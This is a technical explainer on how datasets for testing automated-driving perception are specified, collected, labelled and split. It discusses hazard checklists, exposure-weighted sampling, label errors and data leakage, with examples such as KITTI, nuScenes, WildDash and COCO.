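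Hawkins also interprets DR1 generously. The images were recorded with a different camera from the target car's, but Hawkins accepts them because the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution.

### What equal counts do to exposure

DR4 requires an equal number of images in each class, but German roads have far more speed limit signs than signs warning about particular animals. Hawkins therefore uses only some of the speed limit images and merges the wildlife warnings into a single class. This evens out the counts, but the model can no longer learn to distinguish a warning about deer from one about cattle.

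Including equal numbers of each sign in a dataset helps a model learn the rare ones, but the dataset then doesn't reflect how common each sign is, as with ImageNet. Suppose a model misreads 1% of speed limit signs and 5% of wildlife warnings. Its error rate is 3% on a dataset with equal numbers of each, but 1.04% on a road with 99 speed limit signs for every wildlife warning.

Hawkins wants people who took no part in development to assemble a separate dataset for the final test, which he calls verification. Instead of balancing it in this way, they should add extra images at the extremes of the six attributes, along with combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or that have troubled earlier automated vehicles. As with any enriched test set, converting the score back into misses per 1,000 miles, the unit the procedure started with, requires exposure data.

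### Synthetic fog and rain

Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and filled the gap with synthetic ones. He used generative AI for rain and glare, with people checking random samples, and simple mathematical models for fog. Paterson and colleagues give one such model, which mixes every pixel x with a single haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a blank rectangle of colour C. DeepCert adjusts ε for each image until it finds a narrow range containing the level at which the model first fails. Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps the required 0.90 up to ε = 0.5.

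Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, but this formula applies the same amount of fog across the whole picture. That matters little for a small patch showing one sign, where everything important is at about the same distance, but it matters more for a whole street scene. Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. Because ε = 0.5 is not a visibility in metres, nobody can compare the result with a driver or a weather report until someone measures how ε corresponds to visibility.

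Even a crude simulation of fog can change which model a developer chooses. Paterson and colleagues trained six models to classify seven speed limits. Model 3A was the most accurate on clear images, at 98.8% against 98.4% for 3B, but 3B overtook it once the haze level ε passed about 0.7. Model 2B performed fairly well in haze but badly when the contrast changed. A developer who had left haze or contrast off the list of attributes could have chosen the wrong model for roads with fog or glare.

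In the same experiment, accuracy on one class hardly fell as the haze thickened, because both 3A and 3B assign a completely blank image to that class. This steady accuracy could be mistaken for robustness.

### Working down from the operating domain

This procedure depends on having the right attributes, and six is a short list. One way to find more is to start from a standard inventory of the operating domain. Hawkins follows the structure of ISO 34503, an international standard for describing where and when an automated vehicle may drive. The standard divides conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Each category has subcategories, which the engineer works through until reaching something measurable.

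Listing the attributes makes omissions visible. Four of Hawkins's attributes concern weather and light, and two concern the state of the sign. None describes the road, the background behind the sign or the car's speed, although speed blurs images and a red shopfront could hide a red sign.

*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes five steps for getting from a description of the operating domain to a dataset. The developer describes the domain in ordinary language, identifies its dimensions, writes down the possible scenarios formally, compares an existing dataset with them, and then removes irrelevant data and collects what is missing. Logical rules exclude impossible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles. Rabe finds no established method for tracing from the domain to the data and back, which would let an assessor check which requirement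 any given image serves.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to describe two domains, one for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that uses machine learning. The detailed description must give each parameter's range and how its values are distributed, so developers account for exposure, or how often conditions occur, from the start. EASA sets these objectives without prescribing how to meet them, and Werner and colleagues wrote their framework to fill that gap.

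### Asking what can go wrong with a picture

Inventories of roads and weather describe the world as drivers and road planners see it, so they are likely to miss problems specific to cameras, such as a smear on the windscreen or a reflection between two lenses. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, searched for such problems systematically using a method from the chemical industry called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. In a HAZOP, engineers go through a plant part by part and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each property. For "less flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, they ask what could cause it and what would happen next.

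The computer vision version follows light from its source, through a medium such as air, to the objects it strikes and into the camera, where optics and electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. Zendel and colleagues divided this chain into seven parts with 52 properties in total and applied 17 guide words to each property. For example, applying "less" to the transparency of the medium gives fog, and applying it to the exposure time gives a dark image without detail. Applying a guide word for regular patterns to the positions of objects gives a row of identical things that an algorithm may confuse with one another.

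The 52 properties and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, so the final checklist has 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to a summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in the magazine *ERCIM News*. They hope the checklist will let testers replace a million kilometres of driving with "the right 100 km".

Zendel and colleagues first tried the checklist on datasets for stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distance from two cameras side by side. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant. They then looked for at least one example of each in three popular datasets. They found 34 hazards in the 2006 version of Middlebury, a set of indoor scenes, and 57 in the 2014 version. KITTI, recorded on real streets, had the most, with 76, about a quarter of the relevant entries. All three largely lacked effects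 of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources together.

A long checklist is useful only if its entries are difficult, so Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms and compared their errors in the areas marked as hazardous with their errors over the whole image. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher in the marked areas, by 5% to 123%. Boxes of the same size placed at random had roughly the same error rates as the whole image. The comparison was weakest for KITTI, because the laser scanner that supplied its true distances also works poorly on reflections, glass and very dark surfaces. KITTI had a true distance for 46% of all pixels compared but only 37% of those in the hazardous areas, which shows that a benchmark can contain a hazard without scoring performance on it.

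Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* that different analysts read the same generic entry differently. For a second audit, they rewrote the list as 117 specific entries for stereo vision and searched a wider group of datasets, adding animated films and difficult road scenes. They found 48 of the hazards. Another 50 appeared in none of the datasets, and the rest were doubtful, for instance because the affected area was too small. Two decades of dataset building had supplied no usable example of some ordinary hazards for a car, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera, and a cloud of pollen or leaves covering the whole view.

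### WildDash, a benchmark built from a list of hazards

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues then built a dataset, *WildDash* (2018), from the checklist. They collected dashcam videos from around the world, with permission from the people who had posted them on YouTube, and kept only those that showed at least one hazard. They chose 70 of about 1,800 candidate frames for a public validation set and another 141 for a hidden test set. The task is to label every pixel as road, person, car and so on.

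They had to give up the detailed list because real videos didn't contain enough examples of each hazard, and because it was often impossible to tell which hazard had caused a visible effect. Blur, for example, can come from motion or bad focus. They merged the entries into ten groups, such as blur, occlusion, particles in the air and dirt on the windscreen, and marked each group's severity in every frame as none, low or high. Each group's score compares performance with and without the hazard, so a score of 0.5 means that the hazard halves performance.

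Ten groups with three severities each give 59,049 possible combinations. WildDash's 141 frames cover only a small fraction of these, and it isn't meant to cover them all. It is useful for showing developers that a model is weak in, say, underexposed scenes, but it has too few frames per group to indicate much about how often the model would fail there. A successor has more than 5,000 scenes, and *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes experimental classifiers that pick out hazardous frames before people look at them.

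WildDash also includes 15 frames that a model should reject, among them an upside-down street, an aquarium and pure sensor noise. A model that confidently labels part of the aquarium as road gets a lower score. In Hawkins's design, a separate step can reject images too dark or noisy to use and put the car into a safe state. Both approaches require someone to specify which inputs lie outside the detector's task, in addition to listing the attributes of valid images.

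### Adding the severity of harm

In CV-HAZOP a hazard is anything that costs the algorithm information. A glare spot on an empty wall and one on a child count equally. The National Academies proposed in 2025 that safety benchmarks supply what is missing here. Each dataset should divide its task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. The developer then has to keep the risk, which is harm multiplied by probability, below a set tolerance. Because nobody knows exactly how often each scenario will occur, this has to hold for a whole range of possible mixes. In symbols, the condition amounts to

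Σₛ pₛ · mₛ · hₛ ≤ τ for every mix p in the range

where pₛ is the share of scenario s in operation, mₛ is the rate at which the system fails in it, hₛ is the harm from one failure and τ is the tolerance.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a missed stop sign causes 1 unit of harm on a quiet lane and 20 at a busy junction, and busy junctions make up 10% to 50% of the stop signs a car meets. The tolerance is 0.05 units per sign. Detector A misses 1% of signs everywhere, while detector B misses 3% on quiet lanes and 0.2% at busy junctions. B misses more signs than A under every mix in the range, so an ordinary leaderboard would rank it second. But as busy junctions become more common, A's risk rises from 0.029 to 0.105 and B's only from 0.031 to 0.035, so only B stays within the tolerance across the whole range. Risk changes linearly with the mix, so checking the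 two ends of the range is enough.

It is hard to fix h for a public dataset because the harm from a missed sign depends on the car's speed and brakes and on whether it has a map showing the stop signs, and these differ from one manufacturer to the next. A shared benchmark could instead record facts such as the distance to the sign and the type of junction, so that each user can assign harms for a particular vehicle. The tolerance also has a drawback. The National Academies warn that a single model made safe for every possible mix may be so cautious that it performs poorly, and suggest research into systems that adapt to the conditions they meet.

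Their report recommends analyzing the operating domain together with the data already collected, since a first batch of images often shows kinds of variation that nobody had listed. It adds that researchers still have to develop tools for specifying data requirements and for collecting data to meet them.

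## Collecting the data and finding enough rare cases

A team can use a list of attributes to work out which images it needs, but it still has to decide what to record and which recordings to keep. How it makes these choices limits what anyone can later conclude from a score. Testers can estimate how often a system will fail in use if every moment of operation had a known chance of entering the dataset, but a score on moments picked because they looked interesting describes only those moments.

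### Recording everything

The simplest rule is to record normal operation and keep all of it, or a random sample. Zimmer, Greer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, using fixed roadside cameras on the A9 motorway near Munich. They recorded for 128 days, which produced 12,290 videos of 15 minutes each. In these, software counted 831,969 vehicles, 3,748 cases of a vehicle standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns.

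Because the cameras ran continuously, these counts convert directly into rates, such as about one breakdown per 7,000 vehicles. The rates apply to one stretch of motorway, and their accuracy depends on the software, whose rule-based part can detect only rear-end collisions.

Serious accidents are so rare that even a permanent installation records few of them. One team's public accident dataset, from four roadside cameras and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), contains ten crashes, including cars overturning and catching fire. The crashes span 48,144 labelled frames, but they provide at most ten cases for testing whether a detector recognises an overturned car, all recorded from the roadside instead of from another car.

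Random recording from a moving car yields just as few rare cases. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's engineers found the rare scenes that made up 0.03% of the company's driving, or about one mile in 3,100. The labelled part of KITTI lasts an hour and a half. At Waymo's rate, the same amount of randomly chosen driving would contain less than two seconds of rare scenes.

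### Picking interesting scenes by hand

To build *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) drove two small electric cars, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, through Boston and Singapore. They selected 15 hours of driving from a larger collection, then chose 1,000 "interesting" 20-second scenes from those hours. They looked for dense traffic, rare objects such as ambulances and animals, dangerous behaviour such as jaywalking, and anything else that might be difficult for an automated vehicle. They added some scenes to vary the place, weather and light.

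Because the nuScenes team hand-picked its scenes, 19.4% of the labelled frames show rain and 11.6% show night. These percentages reflect the team's choices, so readers can't use them to estimate how often a car in Boston drives in rain. As with any enriched test set, a miss rate measured on nuScenes also doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. Rare objects remained scarce despite the hand-picking, and the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common.

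Dataset builders don't always treat how they chose their data as information users need. Caesar and colleagues compare 16 driving datasets by size, sensors, number of classes, location and whether they include night and rain. KITTI has 22 scenes from Karlsruhe, recorded with stereo cameras and a lidar, and none at night or in rain. The original Waymo Open Dataset has 1,000 scenes from three places in the United States, 5.5 hours in total, and includes both night and rain. The comparison has no column for how each team chose its scenes, so two datasets could match in every column even if one team sampled at random and the other kept only the hardest moments.

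### Mining large logs

A company with millions of miles of recordings cannot watch them all, so it searches them with software first. Waymo released a dataset in 2025 for end-to-end driving, where one model turns camera images directly into a planned path. The dataset has 4,021 segments from eight cameras. At 20 seconds each, they total about 22 hours, although Xu and colleagues report 12. The recordings come from American cities that Waymo does not name.

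Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, their movements and the road layout in its logs. Xu and colleagues wrote rules that search these labels for situations such as a cyclist losing control or a vehicle cutting across the car's lane. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search the database for some unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles, the automated search kept 6,888 miles. People then reviewed the results and kept 30%, or about 2,070 miles.

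The review shows how often the search kept scenes it shouldn't have, but not how many rare scenes it missed, because nobody reviewed the other 6.38 million miles. If one in every 2,000 of those miles contained a rare scene, the search missed about 3,200 miles with rare scenes, more than it found. It may also have missed the most useful scenes, since a rule that depends on automatic labels can't find a cyclist the labelling software overlooked.

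Motional, another self-driving company, used a different rule with a similar weakness. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, with footage from several cameras and a lidar. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of clips from 1 to 10 using front-camera video from several American cities. Experts checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed about 82% of them. The team kept a clip only if the unusual event had changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule suits the study of driving decisions, but it would exclude a clip in which the car drove past a child without detecting her, because the car's behaviour would not have changed. Such clips are especially useful for testing perception.

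Teams without a fleet can drive to where rare situations are likely to occur. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) spent two years recording with six cameras around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. They changed their routes to pass more construction sites and junctions, then filtered the recordings for accidents, road closures and bad weather. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenarios, or two and a half hours in total.

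Wagner and colleagues also ranked the conditions and manoeuvres in nuScenes by frequency and treated those outside the most common 80% as rare. Night driving qualified because about 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight. But those scenes were picked by hand, so that share is a poor measure of how common night driving is for, say, a taxi service that runs around the clock and drives in the dark every evening.

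### Staging cases, and collecting for aircraft and trains

A team can stage rare cases instead of waiting for them. For Lost and Found, a dataset of 2,239 images, researchers placed small obstacles on roads and filmed them from a car. Staging gives a team as many examples as it has time for, but does not show how often such cases occur. Accidents are also difficult to stage, as Zimmer and colleagues note.

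Aviation researchers often simulate scenes on a computer because public footage from landing aircraft is scarce. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built *LARD*, a dataset for detecting runways. They first defined the operating domain as a cone of positions in front of the runway. An aircraft in the cone is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, at most 4 degrees to either side, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. They also limited how far it can pitch, roll and turn.

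They then rendered the view from positions in this cone with Google Earth Studio, which builds scenes from satellite images. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 rendered images from 40 airports and 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. All the rendered images show clear daylight.

Because a program samples each position, the builders know exactly how likely each one was. Ducoffe and colleagues sampled positions mostly near the middle of each range. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) considered some of the resulting landings unrealistic, so in *LARD 2.0* they revised the ranges and gave every value within them an equal chance. Their version has about 110,000 images from 260 airports, including some with several runways.

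Giving every position in the cone an equal chance of being sampled helps test its edges, but real aircraft presumably spend most of an approach near the centre. A tester can correct for this by weighting each image according to recorded flight paths. The choice of airports is harder to correct for. Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite images. They also discarded runways whose markings were missing or badly degraded in the images. This removes faulty renderings, but it may also remove runways whose paint has actually worn away.

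Railways have even less public data. Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023) describe *OSDaR23* as the first public railway dataset that combines several kinds of sensor with labels for many types of object. They mounted colour and infrared cameras, lidars and a radar on the front of a rail vehicle and recorded 45 short sequences in Hamburg in September 2021. The dataset has 204,091 labels in 20 classes. Because all the recordings come from one city in one month, the dataset can't be used to test how well a detector works with snow on the track.

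*A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) adds 88.2 minutes of labelled recordings from pilot and cooperation projects. The recordings are available only on request from DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's rail network. Research projects determined where and when both datasets were recorded, so neither can be used to estimate how often trains meet obstacles.

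### Keeping the rare cases and the rate

A team can select recordings at random and still collect many rare cases by using stratified sampling. It sorts its recordings into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each one. It can draw far more heavily from the strata that contain rare cases, as long as it writes down each recording's inclusion probability, meaning its chance of being drawn.

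Suppose a fleet has recorded a million scenes, and software tags 10,000 of them as rain at night. The team can label 2,000 scenes. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 20 of the tagged scenes. The team instead draws 1,000 scenes from those tagged as rain at night and 1,000 from the rest. Its detector fails in 100 of the tagged scenes and 10 of the others.

| | Ordinary | Rain at night |
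|---|---|---|
| Scenes recorded | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Scenes labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 990 | 1 in 10 |
| Failures found | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated failures in all recordings | 9,900 | 1,000 |

The raw failure rate is 110 out of 2,000, or 5.5%, which describes no real mix of driving. To correct it, the team counts each failure as many times as the number of recorded scenes it stands for. An ordinary failure counts 990 times and a rainy one ten times, so the estimated rate is 10,900 in a million, or 1.09%. In symbols, the estimate is

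p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ

where N is the number of recorded scenes, yᵢ is 1 if the detector failed in sampled scene i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is that scene's inclusion probability. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

The team's estimate of 10% for rain at night is now also precise enough to be useful, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.9 percentage points. With 20 rainy scenes, the standard error would have been 6.7 points. The overall rate is less exact, with a standard error of 0.31 points instead of 0.23, because the team labelled only half as many ordinary scenes.

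The estimate is unbiased even if some tags are wrong. If the software misses some rainy nights, those scenes stay in the ordinary group and still have a 1 in 990 chance of selection. But each one drawn counts 990 times, so bad tags make the estimate vary more from one sample to the next. It is also better to draw whole scenes than single frames, because frames from the same scene are not independent.

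The method fails when some recordings have no chance of selection, as was true of all the miles that the software rejected in Waymo's search. Adding a random sample of rejected miles and recording the probabilities at every step would have fixed this with modest extra effort. No similar fix is possible for nuScenes, because people picked its scenes for being interesting, without assigning each one a probability of selection. Even with perfect records, weighting can recover only the mix of scenes in the company's logs, so it can't account for snow if the fleet has never driven in it.

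### How well search finds rare objects

Mining depends on search, and until recently nobody had measured how well search works on a large set of driving images. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) did so by having people look at every image. It combines 423,798 frames from 11 driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the successor to WildDash, and covers 90 categories that are rare on the road, such as wheelchairs, firefighters, deer, open car boots and fog. The work took eight months. Annotators spent over 7,000 hours on it, an average of more than a minute per image, and at least two reviews followed the same strict guidelines. The annotators drew more than 513,000 boxes in the training and validation images.

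Even in a collection this large, the 30 rarest of the 90 categories each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than 0.1%, and some appear in fewer than 50. Only one of the 11 datasets, a set of traffic sign photographs, contains all 90 categories.

Embacher and colleagues then tested models that rank images by how well they match either a text description or five example pictures. They scored each ranking by its average precision, calculated here over whole images instead of boxes. Averaged over the 90 categories, the best model scored 14.27% with text and 8.31% with pictures. By a second measure, if 100 images contain an object, about 18 of the best model's first 100 results for a text query would show it.

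Results varied widely between categories. Using text searches, the best model scored 59% for traffic cones, 17% for people with sticks or crutches and 0.1% for donkeys. Searches for cows returned road signs with pictures of cows, and a dirty windscreen could be mistaken for fog. Training another model, BLIP2, on SearchAD's own images raised its score from 9.14% to 12.06%, which is still poor.

For anyone who plans to build a test using search, the most important factor was object size. BLIP2 scored 13.51% on the largest third of the objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. A team that collects images of wheelchair users this way will mostly find people close to the camera. Its detector will probably do well on those images, but the team will learn little about how well it detects wheelchair users 60 metres away, whom a car has to detect in time to brake.

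This is a good reason to treat search results as one stratum and to sample the rest at random. Search is still useful for a team that only needs more training examples, since 18 correct images in 100 is far better than the one in several thousand it would get by looking at random.

Embacher and colleagues, who built SearchAD, criticise earlier collections of unusual scenes because selecting images in advance inflates the frequency of rare objects. In CODA, one such collection, rare classes are often about ten times as frequent as in SearchAD. The team says that SearchAD keeps the natural frequencies because they removed no images, but the images came from datasets whose builders had already made selections. nuScenes supplied about a third of the boxes, and its builders had picked scenes for their rare objects. WildDash's builders had looked for hazards, and researchers had put the obstacles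 in Lost and Found on the road themselves. SearchAD's frequencies therefore reflect a mix of 11 selection rules and can't serve as exposure figures.

### Hundreds of datasets that few researchers use

Some of the missing cases may already be in public datasets. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, searched for papers that cite any of five well-known driving datasets and found more than 26,000. A language model selected those that seemed to present new recordings from real roads, and people checked its choices. This left 647 papers (642 according to the appendix) from 2012 to 2026, with data from nearly 50 countries. A few datasets receive most of the citations, and hundreds receive few or none.

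Yoo and colleagues argue that these neglected datasets would reveal weaknesses that the popular ones don't. They ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent model that plans a car's path, on recordings of bad weather in northern Europe and dense traffic in India. It misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give way to. They also tried SAM3, a general model for outlining objects, which failed on some regional types of ambulance and on road surfaces in bad weather.

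Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are very preliminary. They present selected examples without failure rates or results for the same models on the standard benchmarks. The examples show that the models can fail on such scenes, but not that they fail more often than on the standard benchmarks. Wagner and colleagues offer firmer evidence about Alpamayo 1.5, which averaged 4.69 out of 10 on the test scenarios of KITScenes LongTail. On their scale, a 4 means that the planned path is reasonable but ignores the driving instruction. They also give no matching score for ordinary driving.

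Researchers may also neglect these datasets because many are small, poorly labelled or no longer available. Yoo and colleagues accept that quality is uneven but say nobody has a systematic way to tell the bad datasets from the merely obscure ones. They propose a shared platform that users could search by place, weather and sensor. For a safety team, the most useful addition would be a field for each dataset's selection rule, because without it, pooling hundreds of datasets produces another blend like SearchAD's.

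Such a platform would need weather tags, and Yoo and colleagues tested how well models can assign them. They took 800 frames from the northern European dataset, 100 for each combination of four weather conditions with day or night, and asked three models that process both images and text to name the weather. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best-documented of the three, recognised dense fog in 96% of daytime frames and 65% of night frames. It recognised light fog in 56% of daytime frames and 9% of night frames, while the other two models recognised light fog in 4% and 5% of night frames.

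Some of the errors may come from differences in what the labels mean. The model labelled 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also reported snow on the road. Its snow labels may describe the ground, whereas the people who labelled the dataset were describing the air. Whatever the cause, a team that used the model's tags to collect frames of light fog at night would miss at least nine in ten of them.

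## Labelling, splitting and scoring the dataset

After collecting recordings, a team has to label them, divide them into training and test data, and choose a scoring rule. A mistake at any of these steps can make a detector's score too high or too low, and adding more images won't correct it.

### How wrong labels limit a test

Suppose a detector only has to decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, and a safety requirement allows it one wrong answer in 10,000. The testers have a million images, but 1% of the labels are wrong. A detector that just meets the requirement makes 100 real mistakes and also disagrees with almost all of the 10,000 wrong labels, so the testers count about 10,100 failures, or 1.01%. A detector that makes ten times as many real mistakes would get about 1.1%. Both appear to miss the target by a factor of 100 or more, although the first meets it.

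If a share e of the labels is wrong, the detector fails at rate f and the two kinds of error are independent, the testers measure a failure rate of

e(1 − f) + f(1 − e) = e + f − 2ef

For a perfect detector, the true failure rate f is 0, so the measured rate equals e, the share of wrong labels. A test therefore can't confirm a failure rate far below e.

Assuming that labelling errors are independent of detector errors is optimistic, because people and detectors both have trouble with pedestrians who are dark, distant or half hidden. If both miss the same person, the miss is scored as a success, so wrong labels can hide real failures as well as create false ones.

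### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for label errors. They couldn't check every label by hand, so they used a model to flag items for which it rated another class much more probable than the given one. It flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Five paid workers then examined each flagged image and said whether they saw the given class, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three saw the given class, the researchers counted the label as wrong.

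This happened for 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the set. The true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the 44,560 images that the model hadn't flagged. Across the ten datasets, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average.

Even MNIST had 15 wrong labels among 10,000 handwritten digits. The best methods disagree with only about 13 of the labels, so if all 15 are wrong, these methods must reproduce at least two of the errors. Larger models seem especially prone to this. On ImageNet's mislabelled images, NASNet, a large model from the 2010s, matched the original labels more often than the smaller ResNet-18, and the corrected labels less often. But over the whole test set, correcting the labels didn't change the models' ranking.

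The number of errors also depends on how workers are asked to judge the labels. Tsipras and colleagues collected new labels for 10,000 ImageNet images, using the best guesses of ten models as candidates. When workers judged each candidate separately, as ImageNet's original workers had done, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. Workers who saw the candidates side by side accepted far fewer labels. In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most workers thought the main object was not the one the official label named.

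Corrected labels can also be wrong. Kisel and colleagues compared studies that had relabelled ImageNet's validation images. More than one study had checked 57% of the images, but only 33% of the set had the same label in every study that checked it. Kisel and colleagues then had an expert relabel four classes of small carnivores. The original label was correct for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels and 32% of the polecats. Only one of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and most of the others showed domestic ferrets. Having more non-experts vote on each image would probably not have corrected these labels.

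### Relabelling COCO

In object detection, the usual mistake is a missing label. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled COCO's 5,000 validation images and three other datasets. Workers first marked every possible object with a point. They did this in three rounds so that later workers could add objects that earlier ones had missed. Other workers drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then chose its class.

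The number of labelled objects in COCO rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Most of these additions are not serious errors, since many are tiny and some belong to crowds that COCO's builders had deliberately marked as a single region. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was at least 80% certain, Penquitt and colleagues found 2,685 missing labels, equal to 7.3% of the original number. They also found 3,497 badly placed boxes and only 98 objects with the wrong class.

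Three experts then checked a random sample of 600 images. They estimated that the original labels left out 13.1% of COCO's visible objects and the new labels left out 6.1%. The new labels are much better, but still far too inaccurate for measuring a miss rate of one in 10,000.

Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, scored a mean average precision of 56.9% with COCO's original labels and 52.1% with the new ones. The ranking of the six detectors changed little on COCO but a lot on KITTI. RT-DETR-L, which was trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5% to 27.3%, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and overtook it. The new labels include objects in regions that KITTI's builders had excluded from scoring. The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned its labelling conventions as well as how to recognise its objects.

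Imprecise outlines in the labels can also lower the scores of good models. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) describes corrected outlines for COCO. Models that draw sharper outlines score higher on these than on the originals.

### Repairing labels

Asking several people to label each object independently removes many random mistakes, and the level of disagreement shows which cases are ambiguous. If six of 11 people see a pedestrian and five see a statue, the tester can report that object separately instead of counting it as a clear success or failure. But the labellers must be independent. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting a class for COCO's kitchen objects made people 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. They saw no such effect on KITTI, whose classes are easier to tell apart.

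Experts can also review every apparent failure. Penquitt and colleagues calculated the results of doing this for the boxes Grounding DINO drew on COCO that had no matching label. Reviewing all of them would uncover 98% of the label errors, but only about one box in 48 would reveal one. If reviewers checked only the boxes with the highest confidence, 38% of those boxes would reveal an error, but the reviewers would miss about half of the errors.

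That count included boxes in which the detector had almost no confidence. A safety team only has to review failures at the confidence threshold its system will use, which is much less work. SMIRK's main test, for example, produced 711 false alarms and 191 misses, few enough for one person to examine them all.

If the team reviews only apparent failures, the corrected score can only go up, because the review never turns an apparent success into a failure. To find pedestrians that both the labeller and the detector missed, the team also has to check a random sample of the apparent successes. If it is looking for one such miss in 10,000 images, the sample has to contain tens of thousands of images.

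### Neighbouring frames on both sides of the split

Leakage occurs when information about the test images gets into the training data. With video, the easiest way to cause it is to assign frames to the training and test sets at random, because a test frame may then have been recorded within a tenth of a second of a training frame.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect of data leakage with Cirrus, a driving dataset from Volvo Cars. They trained a detector on five of its seven sequences and tested it on the other two, where its mean average precision was 48.6%. They then replaced some training images with copies of test images. Copying a tenth of the test images raised the score to 59.5%, and copying all of them raised it to 83.5%.

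They also divided KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, using the first 5,231 for training and the rest for testing. This split puts near-duplicates of training images in the test set, because KITTI's numbering evidently doesn't follow the order of recording. For example, training image 1,453 is nearly identical to test image 5,442. Babu and colleagues compared the images using perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar pictures, and found 851 pairs of training and test images with identical codes in KITTI and none in Cirrus.

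Babu and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that studies using KITTI contain a systematic error. They made this split themselves from KITTI's labelled images, and the official test images are a separate set. Their result shows a risk in dividing the labelled images without regard to the original recordings.

Random splits also mislead developers who use a validation score to predict a test score. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), a wheat-head detector scored 80.0% on a randomly chosen validation set and 61.5% on the test set. When each group of similar images was kept on one side of the split, the scores were 70.0% and 62.5%. The test score hardly improved, but the validation score was a more realistic estimate of it.

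Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. Kisel and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's validation images are exact copies of training images but have a different label. A model that has memorized the training label gets these wrong. Removing them raised one model's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5%.

### Revisited streets

Even when each video is kept entirely in the training set or the test set, the same street can appear in both if it was filmed more than once. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studied models that map the lanes, road edges and crossings around a car from its current sensor data. The two datasets most often used for this task, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, were split by time but not by place. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2.

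Lilja and colleagues split both datasets again so that training and test areas no longer overlapped, while keeping a similar mix of neighbourhoods, weather and times of day where they had the information. When they retrained the models, the mean average precision of MapTRv2, one of the best at the time, fell from 72.7% to 26.2% on nuScenes and from 65.3% to 55.2% on Argoverse 2.

Two other findings suggest that the drop reflects memorised places, not just harder test areas. With the old split, a model correctly drew road edges that no camera could see. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points with the old split but by at most 0.7 points with the new one, so the extra frames had mostly helped it memorise places.

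The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about how to build them changed. For instance, training a model to estimate depth as well had seemed to help clearly on nuScenes, but now made little difference.

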